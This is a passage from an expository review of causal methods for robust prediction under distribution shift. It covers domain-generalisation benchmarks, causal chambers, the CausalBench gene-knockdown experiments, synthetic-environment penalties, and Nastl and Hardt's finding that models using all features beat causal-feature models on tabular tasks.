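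These figures support the claim that the correct constraint is the best one. But even the worst constraint, at 72.7 per cent, beat ERM and all 14 other methods on the same task. Part of CACM's advantage therefore probably comes from knowing the lighting in each training image, whichever constraint is used, and CACM cannot remove the influence of an attribute that nobody has recorded.

### DomainBed and later benchmarks

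*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already questioned whether special training methods helped at all. Its test suite, DomainBed, tries the same number of randomly chosen settings for every algorithm on a range of image datasets. Under these conditions, no method consistently beat ERM.

That result is consistent with the theorems about invariance, whose conditions image datasets may not meet. Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ERM so often wins on realistic benchmarks. The available training domains usually do not identify the invariant features, and even when they do, a model restricted to those features may predict poorly in the new domain. Kaur and colleagues add that an algorithm with a fixed constraint may be applying the wrong constraint.

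Average accuracy can also hide the supposed benefit of causal methods. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, argue for judging methods by their worst domain. They prove that a representation containing only some of the causal features can look invariant in training and fail elsewhere, as ICP's single feature does in the example with X₁ and X₂. Their method learns two representations, one with the same relation to the label in every domain and another for whatever is specific to a domain. The two must be independent of each other among images with the same label and domain, and together they must predict the label as well as the whole image does. They report average accuracy similar to that of other methods and better accuracy in the worst domain. They also found that choosing between models by how far they violated these independences worked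 better than standard validation, which would reduce the need for labelled data from the test domain.

A method from 2026 tries to infer the right constraint. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, consider three constraints:

- the representation is independent of the environment within each label;
- the label is independent of the environment given the representation;
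- the representation is independent of the environment overall.

Each constraint corresponds to a different causal structure. The SaCRL algorithm measures how badly a representation violates each constraint and gradually puts more weight on the least violated one. The idea is that a representation can satisfy the correct constraint and still predict well, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one.

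Behnam and Wang report that SaCRL recovered the true structure in simulations and outperformed methods with a fixed constraint on Colored MNIST. They also claim the best accuracy so far on three DomainBed datasets (PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome), whose domains are different image styles or collections. These gains are evidence of better prediction, but they cannot confirm that SaCRL chose the right structure, because the true structure of these datasets is unknown.

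SaCRL's theory also requires training environments that differ in enough ways to distinguish the three structures. It replaces the assumption of one particular structure with the assumption that the environments are diverse enough, which may be just as hard to check. Kaur and colleagues, however, proved that in their own setting, when the causal features differ between domains, observed data are not enough to determine whether the label causes an attribute, shares a common cause with it or is associated with it through selection, so a person has to supply that information.

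Kostin and colleagues tested whether large pre-trained models already have features robust enough to make these methods unnecessary. They used photographs from inside the light tunnel and CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. They kept CLIP fixed and trained linear models on its 512 output features to predict the lamps' brightness. The training images came from the normal set-up, a changed camera aperture and a changed shutter speed. In a new condition, ERM, IRM and a method that minimises the error on the worst training group all had high errors. The three methods had also learned very similar models, which the researchers attribute to flexible features and too little variety among the three training conditions.

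Labelled images from the new condition did help. Kostin and colleagues built 21 candidate models by applying the three training methods to every combination of the three conditions. With few labels, their adaptive procedure performed close to the best candidate, and with more labels it performed close to a model trained on the new condition. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the newly labelled images was less reliable and sometimes did worse than ignoring the old data. The results are averages over only five runs with one physical apparatus and one version of CLIP, so they do not show how newer or larger pre-trained models would behave.

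## Experiments with real interventions

The light tunnel that Kostin and colleagues used is one of two devices called *causal chambers*. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built them so that researchers could test algorithms on real measurements where the right answer is known (*The Causal Chambers*, 2024). A computer changes one setting and sensors record the result, which researchers can compare with a prediction. Biologists can run similar experiments on living cells by suppressing one gene at a time. Such experiments are a harder test of causal methods than simulations, because nobody wrote the equations that produce the data.

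### Laboratory devices with a known causal graph

The light tunnel has a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarising filters, and sensors that measure brightness before, between and after the filters. The wind tunnel has two fans, a hatch and several barometers. The onboard computer can set 32 of the light tunnel's 41 variables and 21 of the wind tunnel's 32, including sensor settings.

Gamella and his co-authors based each causal graph on physics and checked it with randomised experiments. An arrow from X to Y means that an intervention on X changes the distribution of later measurements of Y. A missing arrow is weaker evidence, since an effect may exist but be too small to detect. Some hidden confounding remains. For example, the air pressure outside the wind tunnel affects all its barometers at once.

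Three discovery algorithms each received the type of data they were designed for. GES received observational data from the light tunnel, and UT-IGSP received data from interventions on the same tunnel, without information on which variables had changed. Both recovered the strong, linear effects of the lamp's colour settings on the light sensors and the electric current. Both had trouble with the effects of the filters and of some small additional lights. The effects of these lights show only when the main lamp is dim or the filters block most of its light.

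The polarizing filters show that a method that detects only linear relationships can miss a strong cause. By Malus's law, the brightness behind both filters is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between them. If that angle is spread evenly between −90 and 90 degrees, its linear correlation with brightness is zero, even though turning one filter can take the light from full strength to darkness.

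The third algorithm, PCMCI+, found few of the true arrows in time series from the wind tunnel and did about as well as random guessing, even though the data matched the conditions it is intended for. Gamella and colleagues found a similar gap between simulated and real data when they tested a method that searches for formulas. The method returned Malus's law in every run on simulated data with normal noise, but on real measurements the formula depended on the random starting point.

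Their prediction test bears more directly on robustness. They fitted linear regressions to predict the first light sensor's reading from increasingly large sets of the other variables, then intervened on the lamp, the filters and the sensor settings. The model that used only the causal parents, the lamp's three colour settings, had the most stable error. Models with additional features were more accurate on the training distribution but less accurate wherever an intervention affected one of those features, directly or through other variables. This is the trade-off that the worst-case theorem predicts.

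However, stability alone is a low standard. Gamella and colleagues included a baseline that always predicts the average reading from the training data, and its error also stayed constant, except when they intervened on the lamp's colours.

In another test, a small neural network estimated the position of the wind tunnel's hatch from the pressure curve after a short pulse of the fan. Changing the barometer's sampling setting altered the curves very slightly, but enough to make the network fail. A hospital could cause a similar shift by updating a blood analyser's software.

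### Scoring graphs of gene interactions

Cells have far more variables than a light tunnel, but their causal graph is unknown. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from experiments that used CRISPRi, a technique for suppressing, or "knocking down", a chosen gene. For each cell, the data give the activity (expression) of many genes and which gene, if any, the researchers targeted. One dataset has 162,751 cells from the K562 cell line, with knockdowns of 622 genes, and the other has 162,733 cells from the RPE1 line, with knockdowns of 383 genes. Each also includes more than 10,000 control cells.

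Nobody knows the true graph, so Chevalley et al. score an inferred graph in two ways. The first compares its arrows with databases of known gene interactions. These databases are incomplete, so an arrow missing from them may still be correct, and they are not fully specific to the cell type.

The second uses held-out cells. For each arrow from gene A to gene B, it compares the expression of B in control cells with its expression in cells where A has been knocked down. It measures the difference by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the values in one distribution would have to move to produce the other. If the distributions have the same shape, this equals the difference between their means. Another measure estimates how often a method omits real causal relationships.

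Suppose A raises B and B raises C, each with a coefficient of 0.8, and a knockdown lowers the targeted gene by 2 units. Knocking down A lowers B by 1.6 and C by 1.28, while knocking down B lowers C by 1.6 and leaves A unchanged. The distance is therefore 1.6 for the true arrows A → B and B → C, and zero for the reversed arrow B → A. But it is 1.28 for A → C, which is false because A affects C only through B, and that is far more than for a true arrow whose effect is only 0.3. The distance is good at detecting wrong directions but poor at separating direct causes from indirect ones, which an analyst must do to identify causal parents.

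The methods that used only control cells included PC, GES, NOTEARS, sorting by variance, and GRNBoost, a tree-based method from biology. Those that also used knockdowns included GIES, which extends GES to interventions, and several versions of DCDI, which searches for a graph by continuous optimisation. Chevalley and colleagues found that the methods using knockdowns did no better than those using only control cells, although methods with interventional data do better in simulations. Methods derived from causal theory also did no better than the others.

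Interventions should help in theory, because they can distinguish between Markov-equivalent graphs. Chevalley and colleagues attribute the shortfall to algorithms that handle large numbers of variables badly and make poor use of the interventions. Cells also violate common assumptions. Genes can regulate each other in loops, many expression values are zero, neighbouring cells can influence each other, and the stage of the cell cycle may be a hidden confounder.

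Later work suggests that the knockdowns were informative but the algorithms were failing to exploit them. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on the same benchmark and reports that the winning entries significantly improved on the earlier methods. One of the top performers on the benchmark was very simple. For each pair of genes, it measures how much one gene's average expression changes when the other is knocked down. The Wasserstein score measures something similar, so part of the method's success may come from the scoring.

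Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, could check this on simulated cells with a known graph. They used the F₀.₅ score, which combines the share of inferred arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, giving more weight to the first. With 10 genes, no measurement noise and knockdowns of every gene, the mean-difference method scored 0.80. Two more elaborate methods, DCDI and AVICI (a network pre-trained on simulated causal models), scored 0.90 and 0.92. GRNBoost2, which does not explicitly use interventions, scored 0.53.

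GIES, DCDI and AVICI did worse as the number of genes grew, while the mean-difference method and GRNBoost2 lost little or nothing. GIES's score fell from 0.76 with 10 genes to 0.30 in a differently structured network of 40, and DCDI could not finish within 48 hours on more than 50 genes. On real melanoma cells, Sprengel and Velten judged the methods' performance unreliable. They point to measurement noise, biological noise and the difficulty of handling many genes.

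Replacing real knockdowns with predicted ones does not seem to avoid the problem. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang fed knockdown predictions from four neural networks into four causal discovery algorithms. They conclude that the networks exaggerate the effects and impair recovery of the causal graph.

### Synthetic environments from a single sample

An analyst who wants a robust prediction may not need the whole graph. Yang and colleagues, whose second penalty the account of DRIG mentioned, propose a method that can work with one observational sample and no environment labels. It assumes that the target follows

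Y = g₀(X) + ε

where g₀ is the causal prediction function and the noise ε is independent of g₀(X). The features may include effects of the target, provided that g₀ does not use them.

Under this assumption, the expected squared error of g₀ is the same for records with low predictions as for records with high ones. Reweighting the sample towards either group therefore leaves the average error of g₀ unchanged. Each reweighted version is a *synthetic environment*. The method penalises a candidate function g if its error varies between these environments:

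1. Compute each record's prediction g(X) and squared error R.
2. For each threshold s, compute E[R·1(g(X) ≤ s)] − E[R]·P(g(X) ≤ s), where 1(…) equals one for records with predictions up to s and zero for the rest. The result is zero at every s if the expected error does not depend on the prediction.
3. Square these differences and average them over the distribution of predictions. Call the result T(g).
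4. Choose the g that minimises E[R] + λ·T(g), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, suppose we rank the records by prediction and divide them into quarters. The causal function has an error of 4 in every quarter, and a rival has errors of 1, 4, 4 and 3. The rival's average error is lower, at 3, but its penalty T is 0.0625. The total is 3 + 0.0625λ for the rival and 4 for the causal function, so the method selects the causal function once λ exceeds 16.

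The clinic's two-feature example has the same coefficients and variances as a simulation by Yang and colleagues. In their version, each noise term falls into two clumps, with e close to 2 or −2 and u close to 1.5 or −1.5. The least-squares rule has a squared error of about 0.2 when e and u have the same sign and move the cough score in the same direction, and about 5.3 when their signs differ and they partly cancel. Same-sign records are relatively more common among extreme predictions, so the rule's expected squared error is about 3.1 for predictions near 0 but about 2.1 for predictions near 4. The causal rule 2·X1 has an expected squared error of 4.01 for all predictions.

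With a very large λ, the method nearly recovered the causal rule from 2,000 records. Its error stayed between 4.01 and 4.03 in training and after three different changes to the cough mechanism. Least squares had an error of 2.86 in training, which rose to between 8.93 and 13.86 after the changes.

### What the method has to assume

This result depends on the two clumps. If the features and the target are jointly normal, the residuals of the least-squares rule are independent of the features, so the rule's expected error is the same at every predicted value and its penalty is zero. The rule also has the lowest average error, so the method returns it however large λ is. LiNGAM, the discovery method that infers causal direction from the shape of the noise, fails under normality for a similar reason.

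The additive noise assumption may also fail. If lung damage varies more among heavy smokers than among light ones, the causal function has larger errors where its predictions are higher, and the method penalises the function for this.

Even if both conditions hold, a non-causal function may have constant error. Yang and colleagues exclude this possibility with an *orthogonality condition*, which states that every function with constant error must be uncorrelated with the noise, or E[g(X)ε] = 0. The average error of any such function is

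E[(Y − g)²] = var(ε) + E[(g₀ − g)²] − 2E[g(X)ε]

A function with constant error can be more accurate than g₀ only if the last term is positive. With normal noise, the least-squares rule in the clinic example has an error of 4.01 + 1.23 − 2.46 = 2.78. It is more accurate than g₀ because its predictions are correlated with e. Hidden confounding can also create such a correlation.

Neither the orthogonality condition nor the structural reading of the equation for Y can be tested with data from a single distribution. Yang and colleagues provide a test of whether a function's error is constant, but passing it does not establish that the function is causal. A lung specialist could hardly judge these assumptions or those of the discovery algorithms.

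The method still gives some protection if it fails to find g₀. For any λ above zero, the penalised objective limits the error under reweightings of the sample by predicted value, though the limit loosens as the reweightings become more extreme. This covers a clinic that receives more patients with high predicted damage. Because the reweightings leave P(Y | X) unchanged, robustness to a cold that changes the relation between coughing and damage depends on recovering the causal function.

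Choosing λ is another unsolved problem. In a nonlinear simulation with a neural network, λ = 100 and λ = 500 gave the estimates closest to g₀, but λ = 5,000 gave the lowest worst-case error. That error was 2.30, compared with 5.01 for ordinary training and about 1 for the true causal function.

### Predicting gene activity after unseen knockdowns

Yang and colleagues then used the RPE1 cells from CausalBench to predict the expression of one gene, EIF1, from that of nine others with a linear model. The training data were 11,485 control cells and up to ten sets of cells, each with a knockdown of one of these ten genes. The test data came from 50 knockdowns of other genes.

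With several training environments, the method computes its penalty within each one and averages the results. The analyst can add this penalty to the DRIG objective, which penalises excess error in the training interventions. The table gives the largest mean squared error over the 50 test knockdowns, averaged over 20 random draws of about 5,000 training cells.

| Training interventions | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | New penalty | DRIG with new penalty |
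|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.662 | 0.729 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

With no interventions, the new penalty reduced the worst-case error by a third to 0.741, which was lower than least squares or anchor regression achieved with all ten interventions. Adding interventions hardly changed this error, whereas DRIG improved steadily and overtook the new penalty at five interventions. With ten, the combined method's lead over DRIG was 0.011, about the size of its standard error.

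The combined method and DRIG both did better with seven interventions than with ten. One possible reason is that the full set always includes the knockdown of EIF1 itself, which changes the target's own mechanism and so may violate the assumptions, while a random set of seven includes it only 70 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues kept this knockdown so that their training data would match those of an earlier study, and they describe the analysis as a stress test that need not meet every condition of their theory.

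All the figures except those for least squares are best cases. For every draw, Yang and colleagues recorded the setting of each method that gave the lowest worst-case error on the test knockdowns, which an organisation facing an unknown shift could not do. Least squares has no setting to tune, while anchor regression and DRIG each had six candidate values and the combined method had nine combinations, so the comparison favours the more elaborate methods. The problem may be less serious for the new penalty without interventions. The best λ was always at or near the top of the range, and a value ten times the maximum gave almost the same error, so an analyst who had chosen a very large λ would have done about as well. But the nonlinear simulation shows that a very large λ is not always safe.

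The choice of test knockdowns also favours the alternatives to least squares. Following the earlier study, Yang and colleagues tested the methods on the 50 knockdowns where least squares, fitted to control cells, had the largest errors. The test set therefore includes the worst knockdown for that model, but the worst one for another method may be among the hundreds left out. The table compares the methods only where least squares does badly, so it does not show how often that happens or how much accuracy the other methods lose on easier knockdowns.

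A lower error also does not establish that any method found the causes of EIF1, since nobody knows the true coefficients. Unlike Gamella and colleagues' comparison, this one does not include a rule that always predicts the average. It also has no rule that only shrinks the least-squares coefficients towards zero. Either rule would help to separate the benefit of causal structure from the benefit of more cautious predictions.

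### From the laboratory to ordinary use

The causal chambers satisfy the worst-case theorem's main conditions by design. In the light-sensor test, the features included the known parents, and the physics linking lamp to sensor stayed the same. The stability of the parents-only model confirms that the theorem can describe a real system, but it does not show how often hospital records meet the same conditions. Gamella and colleagues warn that success in the chambers may not carry over to larger systems, and propose them as a sanity check. For a sanity check, failures are more informative than successes. If PCMCI+ cannot find the causal arrows in a wind tunnel, an analyst has little reason to trust it with a less well understood system that violates more of its assumptions.

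Experiments on cells are closer to how these methods are ordinarily used. In the EIF1 test, most genes are missing from the model, and a test knockdown may affect the target through one of them, much as an unrecorded source of pollution could affect lung damage. The improvement over least squares under these conditions is some evidence that robust methods can help even when their assumptions hold only roughly.

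However, these interventions differ from most shifts between organisations. Each knockdown targets one known gene, and the CausalBench filters keep only knockdowns with strong effects. A move from one hospital to another can bring modest changes in the patients' ages, the equipment, the coding rules and the treatments all at once. In the clinic example, a model with all the features remains more accurate than the causal one as long as the changes are modest.

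People also act on what they expect. A doctor orders a blood test because she suspects an infection, so even the presence of a result in the records is related to the diagnosis, and how strongly depends on local habits. Light tunnels and cell cultures lack this effect because they contain no one who chooses what to measure based on the result they expect.

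## Natural shifts in tabular data: causal features against all features

Surveys and official records describe people who react to the institutions that measure them, and no one designed the differences between their populations to favor a particular method. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) used such data to compare models restricted to probable causes of the target with models given every available feature. In all 16 prediction tasks, the models with every feature were the most accurate or tied for first, both in the training population and in a new one.

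### Sixteen tasks and three groups of features

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner and colleagues built in 2023 from datasets with natural shifts. The other two use American surveys of medical spending and household income. The targets include unemployment, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. Most features have a plain meaning, such as age or schooling, so Nastl and Hardt could look up research on whether each one affects the target, which nobody can do for a pixel. They also consulted government sources and a medical practitioner, and then sorted the features into overlapping groups:

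- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- **Arguably causal** features include all the causal ones. They also include features that affect the target but may be affected by it in return, and features whose effect is plausible but uncertain.
- **Anti-causal** features are almost certainly effects of the target, and it is hard to argue that they cause it.

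Some features, such as a person's opinion on gun control in the voting task, belong to none of these groups and appear only in the full set.

The diabetes task has 25 features. Four are causal: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Another 13 are only arguably causal. They include diet, exercise and current smoking, which people change after a diagnosis, and obesity, because insulin treatment can add weight. Six are anti-causal: high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke and current health insurance, which the cost of treatment encourages people to buy.

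The table shows seven of the tasks, with the number of features in each group.

| Target | What separates the domains | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Region (new: New England) | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | Education (new: no high-school diploma) | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | Region (new: the South) | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
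| Hypertension | Body-mass index (new: overweight or obese) | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Death in hospital | Insurance (new: Medicare) | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Correct answer in an online lesson | School | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt tried 50 settings of each of 12 learning methods, or 23 if the training data contained at least two sizeable domains. The methods ranged from ensembles of decision trees to neural networks. Across three feature sets and 16 tasks, they trained 42,000 models. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out records from the training domain, so the tuning did not need labels from the new domain, unlike in the Colored MNIST and EIF1 tests. They then dropped any method that another method with the same features beat in both domains. This last step uses results from the new domain, so every feature set looks slightly better than it would in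 practice.

### The results

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in both domains, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| The arguably causal set matched or beat the causal set in both domains, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models with the causal set essentially predicted the majority class | 7 of 16 |
| The shift gap was significantly smaller with all features than with the causal set | 7 of 16 |
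| The shift gaps of all features and the arguably causal set were indistinguishable | 15 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |

The size of the advantage varied widely between tasks. The plotted accuracies in the new domain span about one percentage point for diabetes and about 20 for income. In the diabetes task, roughly 87 per cent of people in the training domain do not have the disease, so a model that never predicts it is hard to beat on accuracy. Nastl and Hardt therefore repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, and reached the same conclusions.

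The causal set had a smaller shift gap than the full set in only one task, predicting death in hospital, where its models always predicted the majority class. The shift gap of such a model depends only on how common that class is in each domain. Gamella and colleagues' baseline, which always predicted the average light reading, was stable in the same uninformative way.

The result for anti-causal features is more surprising. Models that used only these features did no better in the training domain than always predicting the majority class, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet when Nastl and Hardt added anti-causal features to the causal ones, accuracy in the new domain improved. The cough score in the worked example likewise improved predictions as long as its relation to lung damage changed only moderately.

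Nastl and Hardt also tested five special training methods (IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods) on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None ever beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, and their accuracy was typically between that of models trained on the causal features and that of models trained on the arguably causal features. The methods may have found representations similar to the experts' selections, but Nastl and Hardt point out that the result could also be an artefact of low predictive power.

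They trained another 468,000 models, mostly to check whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and drew 500 random subsets of features for each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full set only in ASSISTments, the online-lesson task. All the subsets that did so lacked the feature recording which skill a question tests, such as rounding.

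That feature is almost certainly a cause of whether a pupil answers correctly, so the exception is not evidence for causal predictors. Nastl and Hardt do not explain it. It may arise because schools teach skills in different orders, so that rounding is familiar in one school and new in another. The skill would then affect answers in every school, but by different amounts.

### What the discovery algorithms returned

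Nastl and Hardt also asked whether an algorithm could choose the causes better than people had. They ran PC and FCI, which infer a causal graph from independence tests, on 14 tasks, and invariant causal prediction (ICP) on the six tasks with suitable training domains. PC returned parents of the target in four tasks, while FCI and ICP each did so in one.

Some of the answers were wrong by the experts' standards. For diabetes, PC and FCI both returned only high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt classify as an effect of diabetes. For unemployment, PC returned occupation, which they accept as a cause, and a measure of recent work, which they regard as a result of being unemployed. For income, PC returned age, which the experts had called causal; occupation and weekly hours, which they had called arguably causal; and insurance through an employer, which they thought had no direct causal link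 to income.

The discovered sets never improved on the arguably causal set. This is some evidence for assumed structure over discovered structure, but the sets also differ greatly in size. A model given only a person's blood pressure has less information than one given 17 features, regardless of which features are causes.

When PC identifies no causes of the target, it may still have found a link to the target but left its direction undetermined. PC's standard tests assume that all variables are of one type, so Nastl and Hardt sorted each continuous variable into five bins. Binning can make two variables look dependent when the exact value of a third would have explained the association.

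ICP's failures are more informative. In four of its six tasks (food stamps, income, college outcomes and hospital readmission), it rejected every subset of the features, which means its tests found no subset with the same relation to the target in all the training domains. ICP should give this result if the target's mechanism differs between domains or if hidden variables confound it. But the samples were also very large, with 121,154 records for income, and a test on that many records can reject a relation that differs only trivially or that the model describes slightly wrongly.

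The income task may break another of ICP's conditions, Peters and colleagues' rule that records must not be divided by an effect of the target. The task's domains are regions of the United States, and Nastl and Hardt note that people move between states for economic opportunities, so where people live may be partly an effect of what they earn.

Newer algorithms did no better in a preliminary trial. Two methods based on *score matching*, which estimate how the density of the data changes from point to point, needed far too much memory to run on the full data (about three tebibytes for income). On samples of 1,000 records, one failed to finish. The other found no causes of diabetes or income, and identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

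### Mild shifts, missing causes and changing mechanisms

As Nastl and Hardt stress, the results do not contradict the worst-case theorem. They argue that its conditions are unlikely to hold in data like these, and that advocates of causal methods should now produce real benchmarks where these methods succeed. Anyone deciding whether to trust the theorem elsewhere should consider which condition failed here.

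The shifts may have been too mild to show an advantage for causal features. The theorem concerns the largest error over a set of possible domains, but each task has only one new domain. A causal model could therefore have the smallest worst-case error and still do worse than a model with all features in 16 ordinary cases. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features became the best choice only after a strong shift. However, some of the real shifts caused large drops in accuracy, the usual measure of severity. The drop was largest in the online-lesson task, and causal features did not perform best there either. A large drop does not give causal features an advantage if it comes from a change in the mechanism that generates the target.

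Sixteen tasks are also too few to rule out that causal features sometimes do clearly better. They did so in none of the 16, but even if the tasks were independent random draws from all tabular problems, that result would be compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with causal features doing clearly better in up to 17 per cent of such problems. Four of the tasks use the same American Community Survey, so the tasks are not independent and the actual upper limit is higher.

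Missing parents are a more certain problem. The causal set for diabetes leaves out obesity, a well-known risk factor, because diabetes can also affect weight. Leaving out such features keeps effects of the target out of the set, but the theorem requires the set to include every parent. The arguably causal set is more likely to include all the recorded parents, but it also includes some effects. In several tasks it is almost the same as the full set, with 39 of 40 features for sepsis, 42 of 46 for hospital readmission and six of seven for lead in children's blood. Neither set gives the predictor that the theorem describes. An organisation would face the same difficulty, because it too would have to choose features without knowing the true parents.

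In the hypertension task, the new domain consists of overweight and obese people, and the training domain contains none. Obesity probably raises blood pressure, but a model cannot learn by how much from records of thinner people.

Causal effects can vary between places. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. They observe that social scientists generally see no reason to expect causal relations to be universal. If the effects of causes vary about as much as other associations do, a model does not become more stable by using only causal features.

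### When domains are reweighted versions of each other

Nastl and Hardt also offer a reason why using all features might be the right policy. Their argument assumes that each domain is a reweighting of the others, with the same kinds of people in different proportions. They claim that if all the weights are positive, the classifier with the fewest errors in one domain also has the fewest errors in every other. If so, an organisation should use every feature it has to approximate that classifier as closely as it can.

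The claim is correct if the weights depend only on the features. Write the new distribution as P\*(x, y) = w(x)·P(x, y), with weights w(x) that are positive and leave the total probability at one. Then

P\*(y | x) = w(x)·P(x, y) / Σ w(x)·P(x, y) = P(y | x)

where the sum runs over the classes. The weight cancels, so each person's risk is the same in both domains and so is the best decision. This is covariate shift.

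Even positive weights can change the best guess if they also depend on the label. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with certain features are healthy and 40 per cent are ill, so the best guess is "healthy". If the new domain gives ill people twice the weight of healthy ones, the proportions become 0.6 to 0.8, or 43 per cent healthy and 57 per cent ill, and the best guess becomes "ill".

The argument can still hold approximately. Doubling the weight of the ill changes the best decision only for people whose risk was between one third and one half. If the features separate the classes well, few people fall in that range, and the old classifier remains nearly optimal. Label shift does more damage when the features are weak predictors, as the causal feature sets often were.

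Another reason the argument favours a large set of features is that the weights cancel only if the model includes every variable they depend on. For example, the programme that helps poor smokers to quit changes the proportion of smokers who are poor, so the clinic's model stays correct only if it includes poverty as well as smoking. A model with every feature is more likely to include the variables on which the domains differ, whether or not they are causes.

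Even under pure covariate shift, the best classifier can have a large shift gap. Suppose a disease affects 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another, and the best classifier predicts that everyone has the disease. If the groups make up 80 and 20 per cent of the training domain, it is right for 84 per cent of people. If the proportions are reversed in the new domain, it is right for 66 per cent. The gap is minus 18 percentage points, although neither group's risk has changed and no classifier using these groups could do better. A shift gap alone therefore does not show that a model relied on unstable associations.

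### Hidden confounding and proxies

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes Nastl and Hardt's findings to hidden confounding. Let U be an unrecorded variable that affects both the features X and the target Y. If the distribution of U changes, P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change at once. P(X, Y | U) stays the same, but a model cannot use this directly because U is unrecorded. Methods that assume pure covariate shift or pure label shift are then making a false assumption.

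A feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the target can help in this situation as a *proxy*, a stand-in for the hidden variable. Suppose, as before, that 70 per cent of poor smokers and 50 per cent of other smokers are ill, but that the clinic has no record of poverty. If half of its smokers are poor, a model that uses only smoking estimates a 60 per cent risk of lung disease for every smoker. The type of health insurance has no effect on the disease in this example. But if 90 per cent of poor smokers and 10 per cent of other smokers have public insurance, adding insurance type to the model changes the estimated risk to 68 per cent for smokers with public insurance and 52 per cent for the rest.

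In a town where only a fifth of smokers are poor, 54 per cent of smokers are ill. The model with smoking alone still predicts 60 per cent. The model with insurance predicts 56 per cent on average, because fewer smokers there have public insurance. An analyst who dropped insurance as non-causal would lose this four-point correction. But the correction depends on a stable relationship between insurance and poverty. If the town gave everybody public insurance, the model with insurance would predict 68 per cent and do worse than the model with smoking alone.

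Reddy and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, in which the environments differed greatly in the average level of a hidden confounder. Y rose with X within every environment but fell with X in the pooled data (Simpson's paradox). An ordinary regression on X learned the wrong direction, and IRM, risk extrapolation and a method that minimises the error of the worst group behaved similarly. The regression learned the right direction when its inputs also included summary statistics of X for each environment, such as the mean and the quantiles. Adding a feature with information about the confounder improved predictions further. Neither remedy needs labels from the new environment.

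Their theoretical argument uses *mutual information*, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let φ be the representation that a model extracts from the features, and let E be the environment. The chain rule for information gives

I(φ; Y) = I(φ; Y | E) + I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)

The left side measures how informative the representation is about the target, and the first term on the right measures how informative it is within each environment. The last term measures how much the representation varies between environments among cases with the same label, which invariant learning tries to reduce. But a representation that contains no information about the environment also has I(φ; E) = 0, and may have lost information about the target within each environment. Reddy and colleagues prove that under hidden confounding shifts, good generalisation requires learning environment-specific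 relations as well as invariant ones.

This explains how extra features can raise accuracy over a range of environments, but it doesn't guarantee that they will in a new one. A relation specific to Ohio is useful in Texas only if the Texan features show how Texas differs. The worst-case theorem was meant for cases where the features don't show how the new environment differs.

Reddy and colleagues report that hidden confounding is common in real tabular benchmarks, and that accuracy in both old and new domains tends to be higher when models learn environment-specific relations. The accuracy result fits their explanation, but hidden confounding is difficult to establish. A change in P(Y | X) between domains can come from a hidden confounder, from an unrecorded cause that affects only the target, or from a change in the target's own mechanism. In their opening example, households with the same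 attributes may receive food stamps in one state but not in another because eligibility rules differ, which appears to be a change in mechanism. Any of the three would make ICP reject every subset of features, as it did for food stamps, so those rejections can't be used to distinguish between them.

### Causally guided features in 2026

Researchers have since reported that causal information improves feature selection under distribution shift. However, none of the 2026 papers below compares its method under a natural shift with a carefully tuned model that uses all features, so they do not overturn Nastl and Hardt's result.

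*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It builds new features from existing ones, for example by multiplying two columns or taking a logarithm. It first runs NOTEARS to label each feature as a direct cause of the target, an indirect cause or neither. Three agents trained by reinforcement learning then choose which group of features to draw from, which operation to apply and which group to combine the first with. Their reward is higher for features built from supposed causes, but they can still use the other features.

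They tested CAFE on American census data, which Nastl and Hardt also used for several tasks. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives found. The first number in each cell is for the training domain and the second is for the new one. GRFG is a similar search without a causal graph.

| Shift | Raw features | GRFG | CAFE |
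|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.811 → 0.688 | 0.812 → 0.633 | 0.799 → 0.737 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.809 → 0.666 | 0.750 → 0.392 | 0.804 → 0.765 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.688 → 0.597 | 0.757 → 0.371 | 0.789 → 0.721 |

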